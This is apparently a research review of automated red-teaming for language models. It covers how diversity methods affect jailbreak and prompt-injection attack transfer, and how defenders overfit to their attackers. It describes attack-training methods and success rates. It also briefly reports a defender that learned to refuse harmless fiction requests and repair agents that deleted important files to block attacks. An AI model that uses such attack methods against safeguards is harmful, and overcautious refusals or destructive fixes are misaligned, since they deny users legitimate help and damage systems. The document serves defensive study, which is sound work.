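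Tava's second study may already have produced the attacks needed for a rough test. At iteration 12, the attackers trained against the learning and frozen defenders had similar success rates against the original Phi-4-mini (50% and 61%) but very different variety (ADRs of 0.891 and 0.496). Replaying both sets of attacks on a few unrelated chatbots would show how well each transfers. A difference in transfer would not prove that variety was the cause, because one attacker also trained against a changing defender. Finding no difference would still be some evidence that an attacker can lose half its variety without its attacks becoming more specific to one model.

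## Whether pressure towards diversity makes attacks more general

Rewarding success alone tends to narrow an attacker, so researchers have tried several ways of pushing it back towards variety. They differ in what they diversify:

- An archive, such as the MAP-Elites grid, keeps different kinds of attack.
- A novelty reward pays the attacker for wording, meaning or behaviour unlike what it has produced before.
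- A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward.
- A population varies the opponents instead of the attacks.

Most papers on these methods report how varied the attacks are and how often they work on the training defender. Far fewer report how often the same attacks work on other models.

Variety can also help an attacker that gets several attempts, even if no single attack becomes more general, because only one has to work. To show that diversity makes attacks more general, a study has to find that the average attack loses less effectiveness when it is used against another defender.

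### Archives

An archive doesn't guarantee that attacks transfer. Mitra's grids held many kinds of attack, but few of those attacks drew harmful replies from other Gemma generations. Attacks from the Rainbow Teaming grids transferred better, but neither study repeated its search without the archive, so we can't tell whether the archive helped. The Core War experiment compared searches with and without an archive, but only on success against training opponents.

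Someone also has to choose the categories. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that Rainbow Teaming produces diverse attacks but needs more curation of what counts as diverse. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds that Rainbow Teaming's archive had to start from prompts that people had collected.

The larger problem for transfer is that the usual categories describe the attack, not the weakness it exploits. An archive could instead sort attacks by which defenders they beat. Three training defenders would give seven cells for successful attacks, including one for attacks that beat all three. The search would then keep the best general attack even if specialised ones scored higher.

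### Novelty search and diversity in games

Novelty search scores individuals by how unusual their behaviour is. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, applied it to simulated predators and prey. They described each robot's behaviour with four numbers: the length of the chase, its average distance from the other robot, its average speed and its average distance from the nearest wall. A robot's novelty is the average distance between its four numbers and those of its k nearest neighbours, among both current robots and a stored sample of earlier ones:

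N(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, xᵢ)

In one version, novelty alone decided who reproduced. In another, a robot had to reach the median fitness of its generation before its novelty counted. After each run, the researchers tested the best robots against the best opponents from every version of the experiment. These are some of the averages over 30 runs:

| Selection rewards | Predators' captures | Prey's escapes | Predator coverage | Prey coverage |
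|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 88% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Novelty only, on both sides | 87% | 37% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Novelty, above median fitness | 91% | 48% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Selecting for novelty clearly increased coverage, which measures how evenly a run explored the range of possible behaviours, and some of the new behaviours were good. With fitness alone, 23 of the 30 runs typically settled on predators that chase at full speed, while novelty also produced predators that wait by a wall and ambush the prey. But no version that selected for novelty did significantly better than fitness alone, and prey selected only for novelty did much worse.

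The final test was close to a test on held-out defenders, because most of the opponents came from other runs. However, every version drew its training opponents from a hall of fame, which may already have provided much of the protection that diversity would offer. Gomes and colleagues also tested robots one at a time, so the results don't show whether a varied group would together have beaten more opponents.

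Chong, Tiňo and Yao focus on this question in *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*. They returned to the iterated prisoner's dilemma with four levels of cooperation and compared plain co-evolution with ten variants meant to preserve variety. Some variants raised the mutation rate, some used fitness sharing, and another used Pareto co-evolution, which treats each opponent as a separate objective. Under Pareto co-evolution, a strategy ranks at the top unless some rival does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, so a specialist survives if it is the only strategy that beats a particular opponent.

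The mildest-sounding variant, reduced virulence, penalises strategies for winning too much. If f is a strategy's score as a share of the best score in the population, its adjusted score is

f′ = 2f/v − (f/v)²

With v = 0.75, a strategy that scores three-quarters as much as the leader gets an adjusted score of 1, and the leader gets 0.89.

Chong and colleagues tested the evolved strategies on 100,000 random opponents and on 20 strong ones, each the best of a million random strategies. More variety did not necessarily produce strategies that generalised better. The researchers also scored each population as an ensemble, which wins if any of its members would have won. Where a population had split into specialists that beat different opponents, the ensemble generalised significantly better than its individual members.

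An attacker that can try every stored prompt is in the same position as the ensemble, but one with only a few attempts would have to work out which prompt suits the defender it is attacking.

Their scoring also shows that generality doesn't require variety. Only wins counted, and under that rule always defecting does best on average against any mix of opponents, so a population made up entirely of always-defectors would generalise as well as possible despite having no variety.

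### Novelty rewards for language models

For language models, the usual novelty reward pays the attacker for prompts whose wording or meaning differs from its earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues wanted to reward different tactics, because an attacker can easily look diverse by using the same trick on many topics. Their attacker writes a series of attacks at one goal. A program turns each attack into a list of numbers and removes the part that reflects the goal, leaving mostly style. The diversity reward for the latest attack is then

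D = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attack in the series)

The program multiplies D by the success score. An attack with a success score of 0.9 that nearly repeats an earlier one, with D = 0.1, earns 0.09. A less reliable attack with a new style, scoring 0.5 with D = 0.4, earns 0.20. (A penalty for length stops the attacker from raising D by adding irrelevant text.)

| Attacker | Success on GPT-4 Turbo | Diversity of style |
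|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Usual novelty reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| Specific goals, no series | 89% | 0.31 |
| Series of attacks with the style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The style reward preserved much more variety than the usual novelty reward. The researchers thought the attacks from the usual reward looked fairly uniform despite their diversity score. But GPT-4 Turbo was the only defender, so the results don't show whether the attacks transfer. The success rates also come from a general moderation model, and the attackers that wrote attacks in series had mostly learned to get something flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the specific goal the attacker had received, these attackers succeeded only 3% of the time.

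According to *DiveR-CT*, novelty rewards that compare new prompts with past ones encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

A cruder remedy is to reward unpredictability in the attacker's choice of words. The standard measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. But one strategy can be worded in many ways. Suppose we treat an attack's opening as a single choice. An attacker that picks evenly among eight ways of introducing a fictional story has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.08. An attacker that picks evenly between two different strategies, each with a fixed opening, has an entropy of only log 2, or about 0.69, so an entropy bonus would favour the first attacker even though it has only one strategy.

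Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to stop their attacker from settling on fiction in this way. They trained three copies against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps. The first had no countermeasure. The second received a bonus when the entropy of its first few words fell too low. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which rescales the training updates so that increases and decreases in entropy balance.

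| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average distance between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO kept entropy steady but did not change the dominant strategy, and nearly all the sampled attacks were still presented as research for a novel. The bonus lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points and added screenplays, documentaries and training courses, which are similar pretexts. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a reward for diversity has to measure strategies or meanings, not individual words.

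### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker that maximises reward gains nothing by using more than one of several equally good prompts. A GFlowNet is instead trained to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so if three prompts have rewards of 4, 4 and 2, it should produce them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, define the reward of a prompt x as

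R(x) = h(x)^(1/β) · p₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here h(x) is the probability, according to a classifier, that the defender's reply is harmful, averaged over several replies. The other factor, p₀(x), is the probability that the untrained attacker would write the prompt, which favours natural-sounding text. If p(x) is the trained attacker's probability of writing it, training minimises

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

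This is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z. Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, which nobody can compute, so the program learns an estimate of it during training.

The constant β controls how strongly the attacker favors successful prompts. Suppose two prompts sound equally natural, but one has an h of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The attacker should write the better prompt 1.5 times as often with β = 1 and 58 times as often with β = 0.1, which is almost a collapse onto one prompt. Larger values of β keep more variety but include many prompts that rarely work.

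Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They collect every prompt from the first stage that passes thresholds for harm and naturalness, then train a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate all of them equally.

They trained several attackers against Google's Gemma 2B and replayed 1,024 prompts from each on ten other models. The table gives average success rates over five runs, judged by Llama Guard:

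| Attacker | Gemma 2B (home) | Gemma 1.1 2B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Average of all ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given examples | 18.3% | 17.5% | 8.1% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Rewarded for success only | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| Novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 12.3% | 5.2% | 43.6% | 13.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 77.2% | 27.4% | 66.6% | 49.7% |

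The attacker rewarded for success alone worked almost every time against the Gemma model it was trained against, but never against nine of the ten other models, including the next release of the same model. This is a clear case of overfitting, but the attacker produced almost identical prompts within each run, so its results represent about five distinct prompts, not thousands. The full GFlowNet attacker was slightly less successful against the model it was trained against and far more successful against the others.

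The row for the novelty reward is no evidence against novelty, because that attacker never succeeded on Gemma 2B and had nothing to transfer.

The varied attacks trained against Gemma still succeeded much less often on Llama 2 (27.4%) than on Gemma (85.2%). When Lee and colleagues trained the full method directly against Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 62.7% of the time. About 22 points of the drop therefore come from Llama 2 being harder to attack, and the other 35 from the attacks being made for Gemma. Compared with untrained prompts, training on Llama 2 raised the success rate there by 55 points and training on Gemma raised it by 19, so about a third of the possible gain carried over. There are no results for Llama 2's attacks on Gemma, so part of the 35 points could be because the search against Llama 2 found better attacks in general.

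Sampling in proportion to reward may also explain less of the transfer than the comparison suggests. After the first stage alone, the GFlowNet did worse than the untrained attacker, both on Gemma and on average elsewhere. The transfer appeared only after the second stage, which recovers successful prompts from the whole training run and gives them equal weight, similar to a hall of fame for attacks. An attacker rewarded only for success might also transfer better if a fresh copy imitated all the prompts that succeeded during its training. Lee and colleagues tried the second stage with the novelty-rewarded attacker, but it had found no successful prompts to imitate. They did not report trying it with the attacker rewarded only for success.

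Lee and colleagues also reused the stored prompts to attack new models. They scored the prompts on each new model, kept the ones that worked and repeated only the second stage. The adapted attackers succeeded more often than the original one did. A broad collection can therefore help an attacker adjust to a new defender even if many of the prompts don't transfer.

GFlowNets can also collapse. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute this to unstable training and noisy rewards. Their method compares prompts in pairs to avoid estimating Z. At the target distribution, log p(x) − log R(x) is the same for every prompt, so subtracting one prompt's value from another's cancels Z. They report more successful and more varied attacks, which is again evidence about variety.

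### Retraining the defender and resetting the attacker

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues found that even GFlowNets stay with weaknesses that are easy to find. Their method, *Active Attacks*, removes those weaknesses during the search:

1. Train the attacker against the current defender and store the prompts that succeed.
2. Fine-tune the defender to refuse the stored prompts.
3. Reset the attacker to its original weights and start again.

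After a set number of rounds (five by default), a fresh attacker learns to imitate the prompts from all rounds. The reset is an important difference from ordinary co-training. In Tava's experiments, a learning defender only delayed the attacker's narrowing, but here each attacker can become narrow without much harm because the next one starts afresh and has to find different attacks.

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the GFlowNet's example prompts all fell into one category of harm, even though they seemed varied by the usual distance measure. With the new method, the prompts covered six of eleven categories. The extra fine-tuning added only about 6% to the training time.

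Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen model to refuse the GFlowNet's prompts and another to refuse prompts from Active Attacks, then tested each method against the copy trained on the other's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the GFlowNet 0.07%. The paper presents this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the ratio depends heavily on its very small denominator. Averaged over four defenders, the rates are 28.1% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 117. The success rate of Active Attacks against Qwen also varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points.

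These figures are good evidence that Active Attacks finds weaknesses that the GFlowNet misses, but they aren't evidence of transfer to other models, because both copies come from the model that the attackers had trained against. On the four unmodified defenders, the more varied prompts succeeded 88.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.6% for the less varied ones.

In the paper's section on transfer, Yun and colleagues used the prompts made for Qwen2.5 1.5B to fine-tune nine other models, then measured how well those models resisted attacks from all the methods together. Some attacks evidently carried over, since Llama 3.2 3B still gave harmful replies to about 55% of the attacks after fine-tuning on the least useful set of prompts. But the rates aren't broken down by attacker, so we can't tell from them whether the varied attacks transferred better.

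The judge may also make attacks in this line of work look more general than they are. Yun and colleagues list one successful prompt that asks for the usual treatment for tetanus, which Llama Guard classifies as specialised advice. Any helpful chatbot would answer that question, so the prompt would pass a transfer test without exposing a weakness. Lee and colleagues used an earlier version of the same classifier. Such false successes would inflate the transfer rate of a varied attacker more than that of an attacker that repeats a single prompt, because a varied attacker has more chances to find them.

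### A league of opponents

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play StarCraft II, trained in a league of three kinds of agent. Main agents trained to be good all-round players by playing against themselves and frozen copies of past players. Main exploiters trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of all three kinds joined the league, and the exploiters regularly started again from an earlier state, much as the attacker does in Active Attacks.

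The league gave players more practice against opponents they tended to lose to. One way to do this is to choose each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − w)², where w is the player's win rate against it. If a player beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so about 71% of its games are against the hardest opponent. If the player starts losing to an old opponent it used to beat, it soon plays that opponent more often.

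Main exploiters are supposed to overfit. One that beats only the current main agent is still useful, because the main agent then learns to fix that weakness. The main agents became general enough to rank above 99.8% of active human players, none of whom were in the league. They had also learned from a large collection of human games before joining the league, so their generality can't be attributed to the league alone.

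### General attackers with specific attacks

OpenAI found a similar benefit from varied opponents while developing GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues ran early self-play experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Adding many defenders helped, especially when they resisted different types of attack, because no single strategy worked against all of them.

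In one run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. The team treats this as a success because the attacker had learned to examine each defender and tailor its attack.

Varied opponents can lead to specific attacks. Suppose, for example, that there are three defenders and one general prompt that works 60% of the time on each. For each defender, there is also a special prompt that works 90% of the time on that defender and 10% of the time on each of the other two.

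| What the attacker can do | Best choice | Success during training | Success when replayed on the other defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without knowing which defender it faces | The general prompt | 60% | 60% |
| Test the defender first | That defender's special prompt | 90% | 10% |

An attacker that can't identify the defender should use the general prompt, because any one special prompt would work only 37% of the time on average. But GPT-Red can send test attacks before it submits one, and its reward depends only on the defender chosen for that round, so training favours the special prompts. The attacker becomes general in the sense that it can beat all three defenders, but its individual attacks become more specific.

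A developer who wants attacks that transfer would have to reward each finished prompt for its success across several defenders. Zou and colleagues chose their suffixes this way. The developer might have to accept a lower success rate on each training defender, as in the example, where the general prompt's success rate is 30 points lower.

The run with nine defenders shows that the attacks were specific, but it doesn't show how the attacker would do against a new defender, because all nine had taken part in training. Better evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which observed that attackers trained against one unchanging defender did worse against held-out ones, though it has published no figures.

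### Evidence of transfer and evidence of variety

The two-stage GFlowNet is the only method with published figures showing that a more varied attacker transferred much better than a collapsed one trained on the same defender. That benefit may come from retaining earlier successful attacks, and the attacks kept only about a third of the possible gain on Llama 2. Other evidence suggests that training against varied opponents makes the attacker more general, but it comes largely from OpenAI's brief reports, and the attacks themselves can become less general.

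The language-model results so far support only the claim that archives and novelty rewards make attacks more varied. In the games, neither novelty search nor the other diversity methods reliably produced individuals that did better against unfamiliar opponents, which is some reason to doubt that variety would improve the average attack. The game results give more reason to expect variety to help an attacker that can keep many specialised attacks and choose among them.

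## Whether the defender overfits the attacker instead

A defender can also overfit its attacker by learning to resist only the attacks it trained on. It will then do very well against that attacker while others still get through. The earliest clear measurements of this come from image classifiers, where researchers can easily swap in a stronger attack and count the wrong labels.

### Catastrophic overfitting

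Adversarial training attacks each training image and then adjusts the classifier's weights so that it labels the altered image correctly. It looks for weights θ that minimise

Σ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with every pixel's change at most ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's alteration and L the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so training uses an attack to approximate it. The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

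*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several versions of FGSM and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack. The perturbation limit ε was 8 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
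| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues named the failures in the first and fifth rows catastrophic overfitting, and suggest that the classifier overfits to a restricted set of changes. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel by exactly 8, up or down, so the classifier never trains on smaller changes. With a random start, each pixel's change begins between −8 and +8, moves up or down by 8, and is then clipped to that range, which leaves about half the pixels short of the limit. A step of 16 takes every pixel to the limit wherever it started, and the failure returns.

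The failure is sudden. In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD dropped sharply around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped on both training and test images. The classifier had therefore overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would have seen an improvement.

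### Defenders that weaken the attack

A classifier trained against a one-step attack such as FGSM can do well in training without becoming robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the classifier can instead reshape its own gradients so that the attack becomes too weak to find the alterations that would still fool it. This is called gradient masking.

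Tramèr and colleagues studied an Inception v3 network that had trained against a one-step attack on ImageNet. They compared the loss caused by the one-step attack with the loss caused by a stronger attack that takes many steps. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. They also tested one-step attacks made for several networks on both versions. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered images that each version misclassified:

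| Attacks made for | Tested on ordinary Inception v3 | Tested on adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6% | 35.6% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 36.4% | 26.6% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |

The ordinary network was most vulnerable to attacks made for it, but the adversarially trained network was least vulnerable to its own. An attacker could raise the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to about 36% by using attacks made for another network. The attacks made for the adversarially trained network were also weaker than most others against the ordinary one. If the adversarially trained network had only learned to recognise its own attacks, those attacks should have stayed strong against other networks.

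Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds to the training data attacks made for other networks whose weights stay fixed. The classifier can't weaken these attacks by changing its own gradients, so it has to resist them. They prove that a classifier that resists its training attackers will also have limited error against a future attacker if that attacker isn't much stronger on average, but nobody can check this condition in advance. Still, one of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition in which rival teams supplied the attacks.

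*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) later connected the two failures by attributing catastrophic overfitting to gradient masking. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists fixes, such as better starting points for the attack and a penalty that keeps the gradients of altered and unaltered images similar, but argues that they don't adequately explain the mechanism behind the overfitting. Researchers still have to guard against catastrophic overfitting when they train with little compute. *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid it.

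Most language-model attackers don't use the defender's gradients, so this form of gradient masking isn't the main concern with them. But a defender can still stop its attacker from improving, as happened when Bullwinkel and colleagues began with both the attacker and the defender untrained.

### Go programs that keep losing to new attackers

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that an attacker could beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested whether training could remove this weakness.

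KataGo's developer was already starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker never beat the December 2023 version of KataGo, but a further-trained version of the attacker won 65% of games against it when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added positions from the new attack to the practice games. Another further-trained version of the attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo, which examined 65,536 positions per move.

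One attacker also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more. Its training used about 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

The researchers then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each defensive turn, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Searching 256 positions per move, each new defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against. The ninth defender also beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every round.

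It did much worse against attackers that had trained after it was finished:

| Attacker | Positions the ninth defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new attacker that never met the earlier defenders | 512 | 81% |
| The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Training the ninth attacker took 26% of the computation spent on the defender, and training the new one took less than 5%. Both attackers still used rings of stones, with variations in the ring's size and contents. Human players find all the variations about equally easy to handle, so the defender seems to have learned particular shapes rather than the danger they have in common.

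The training gave some protection. Once the original attacker could beat an undefended KataGo that searched little, it quickly learned to beat one that searched more. The new attacker never learned to beat the ninth defender when that defender searched more. A second new attacker, which started from the finished original attacker, also failed when the defender searched deeply. The defender might have learned more from a wider range of attackers, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

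### Language models trained on two templates

Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that defences for language models often look strong on fixed attacks but fail against attackers who can adapt to them. Even a small change in how an attack is presented can be enough. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 prompt injections by hand so that the agent would carry out several ordinary steps before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the injection's location and the tool to be misused the same. The success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, which checks an agent's actions.

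One remedy is to train the defender on attacks from an adaptive attacker, but those attacks may vary very little. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an existing set of fixed attacks plus prompt injections from RL-Hammer, an adaptive attacker whose attacks concentrated on two templates. The defender became better at resisting its training attacks, but on one unseen family, from the InjecAgent benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

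He and colleagues describe this as a failure to improve robustness to held-out strategies, but their fuller results are more mixed:

| Measure | No defence | Trained on the attacks | The same, with reasoning about the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of unseen fixed attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Success of an adaptive genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, with no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

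Training the defender on the attacks reduced the average success rate of unseen attacks, but made the defender somewhat worse at ordinary work. Defense improved against some attack families, though it worsened against at least one. The adaptive search used only 40 test cases, so the drop in its success rate from 57.5% to 40.0% is a difference of seven cases.

The last column shows a larger improvement. He et al. trained this model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from what the user asked for. The user's request stays the same however an attacker rewords an injection, so this check depends less on what the training attacks looked like. How much a defender overfits therefore depends on what it learns to look for as well as on the variety of its attackers.

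He and colleagues also tried to make the attacks more varied. They rewarded the attacker for strategies poorly explained by a running list of earlier ones, and trained a new defender on the attacks from each stretch of 50 steps. With this reward, the success rate of an unseen attack family fell from 50% against the first defender to 20% against the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. This is only modest evidence that variety helps, because the final rates differ much less than the initial ones. The full method, RETA, combines the varied attacks with reinforcement learning and the check on the user's task. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%.

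Yang and colleagues co-evolve the attacks and the defender. A search program looks for injections that still beat the current defender, favouring ones that take effect late, and the defender then trains on them. When they instead trained a Qwen2.5 defender on a fixed set of attacks, the success rate of those attacks fell to zero within ten rounds. After training, that defender still failed on 9.7% of attacks in their main test, compared with 4.2% for the co-evolved defender.

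Yang and colleagues also tested the co-evolved defender on two sets of adaptive attacks from other researchers, which succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. Those are good results against unfamiliar attackers. A third test is weaker evidence because its attacks came from the method's own search program, although the defender hadn't trained on them. On these tests, they compared the co-evolved defender with other published defences but not with their own fixed-attack version, so it is unclear how much co-evolution contributed to its generality.

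### GPT-5.6 against stronger attacks

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are more encouraging. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's stored attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left one dataset in each area and all the agentic coding tasks out of training.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
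|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, unseen datasets and unseen coding tasks | GPT-Red, apparently throughout | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |
| Scenarios from the public injection competition | GPT-Red, with access to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Replayed attacks from the public competition | People | Resisted all of them |

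The first three tests show that GPT-5.6 learned more than the exact attacks in its training data. But they mostly use GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied that data, so they can't rule out overfitting to the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to produce. The second test is the most demanding because GPT-Red could try draft attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. Even there, a failure to break GPT-5.6 could partly reflect GPT-Red's limits, just as the later Go defender looked safe against the attackers used in its training.

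The human attacks come from a different source, but people wrote them for older models, and the test only replays them. The perfect score would be especially weak evidence if the set was the 95 published attacks that had already failed on every closed model in the competition. Wallace and colleagues also report an improvement over GPT-5.1 on direct injections from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack each other's prompts. A harder test would have people, or another company's trained attacker, write new attacks against GPT-5.6.

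GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks, so a smaller experiment better shows the effect of the attacker alone. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on direct injections from held-out tests.

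### CHASE and the cost of caution

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of attackers used to train a defender. Its attacker is a 14-billion-parameter model that starts with no examples of jailbreaks and learns only from reward. Its defender, Llama 3.1 8B, trains on the attacks that worked. A second copy of Llama then received the same training, but with attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model revises its prompt after each refusal.

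Their measure of harm, the StrongREJECT score, is

(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate how convincing and how specific the reply is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and a reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.63. These are the average scores over two sets of 100 harmful requests:

| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR's attacks | Trained on CHASE's attacks |
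|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP, a branching search | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP, persuasion techniques | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The defender trained on PAIR overfitted badly. PAIR's score against it fell by 79%, but the average score of the other four attacks fell by only 9%. Training on CHASE's attacks lowered the average for those four by 51%, and lowered the score for PAIR, which that defender had never trained on, by 24%. The paper's headline figures are average reductions of 29% for the PAIR-trained defender and 43% for the CHASE-trained one. They understate the contrast because the 29% includes the reduction for PAIR itself.

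Markasserithodi and colleagues think their attacker discovered framings that many jailbreaks share. The results fit that explanation, but the shared framings are largely fictional, and the defender seems to have become cautious about fiction in general. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it answered 44% of questions overall, including 76% of those about definitions but only 8% of those set in games or stories. The breakdown doesn't include the model before training, so some of this caution may not be new. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, so a test made only of those would have missed the problem. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

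Refusing fiction is also a kind of overfitting, because the defender has learned a surface feature of its attacker's prompts. Harmless requests with that feature can reveal the problem, as can attacks without it, but held-out attacks that share the feature can't. A similar problem occurs in software repair. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents patch a vulnerable web application and found that a team working without an adversary sometimes stopped attacks by breaking the service, for instance by deleting important files.

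More rounds of training strengthened CHASE's defender, lowering its average score against the five attacks from 0.27 after one round to 0.16 after two and 0.12 after three. Meanwhile, the replies the attacker obtained became much less convincing and specific, but it got past refusals 76% of the time, up from 51%, so counting only non-refusals would make the attacker appear to be winning.

### How the two kinds of overfitting interact

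An attacker that repeats a few strategies gives its defender little else to learn from, so the defender may learn to block those strategies by their surface features. The attacker can then earn rewards with small variations that get past this particular defender, which gives it less reason to find more general attacks. RL-Hammer's two templates are an example of the first step, but the second doesn't always follow. The last Go attacker used a variation that beat the latest defender and every earlier one.

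A transfer matrix can separate the two kinds of overfitting, but they push its diagonal in opposite directions. An attacker that overfits does unusually well against its own partner, while a defender that overfits makes its partner do unusually badly. Suppose we train two pairs separately, A1 with D1 and A2 with D2. We freeze the attackers and test them on each defender before and after its last turn of training. These success rates are invented:

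| | D1 before | D2 before | D1 after | D2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 65% | 45% | 15% | 35% |
| A2 | 45% | 65% | 35% | 15% |

Before the defenders' last turn, each attacker does 20 points better against the defender it co-evolved with than against the other defender, a sign that the attackers have overfitted. Each defender's last turn then lowers the success of the attacker it co-evolved with by 50 points and the other attacker's by only 10, so 40 points of the defender's improvement are specific to the attacker it co-evolved with.

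If we averaged the two stages, attackers would succeed 40% of the time against both their partners and strangers. The joint-policy correlation formula would then give a loss of zero, even though both sides had overfitted. The result therefore depends on which side trained last. In the Go experiment, the ninth defender nearly always beat the eighth attacker, which it had trained against, but often lost to the ninth attacker, which was trained against it afterwards.

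If a defender masks its gradients, the attacks made for it are weak along their whole row, against other defenders as well as their own. If the attacks instead fail against that defender but still work against others, the defender has learned to resist them specifically. A defender that refuses too much can look robust down its whole column, so the matrix also needs a row of harmless requests.

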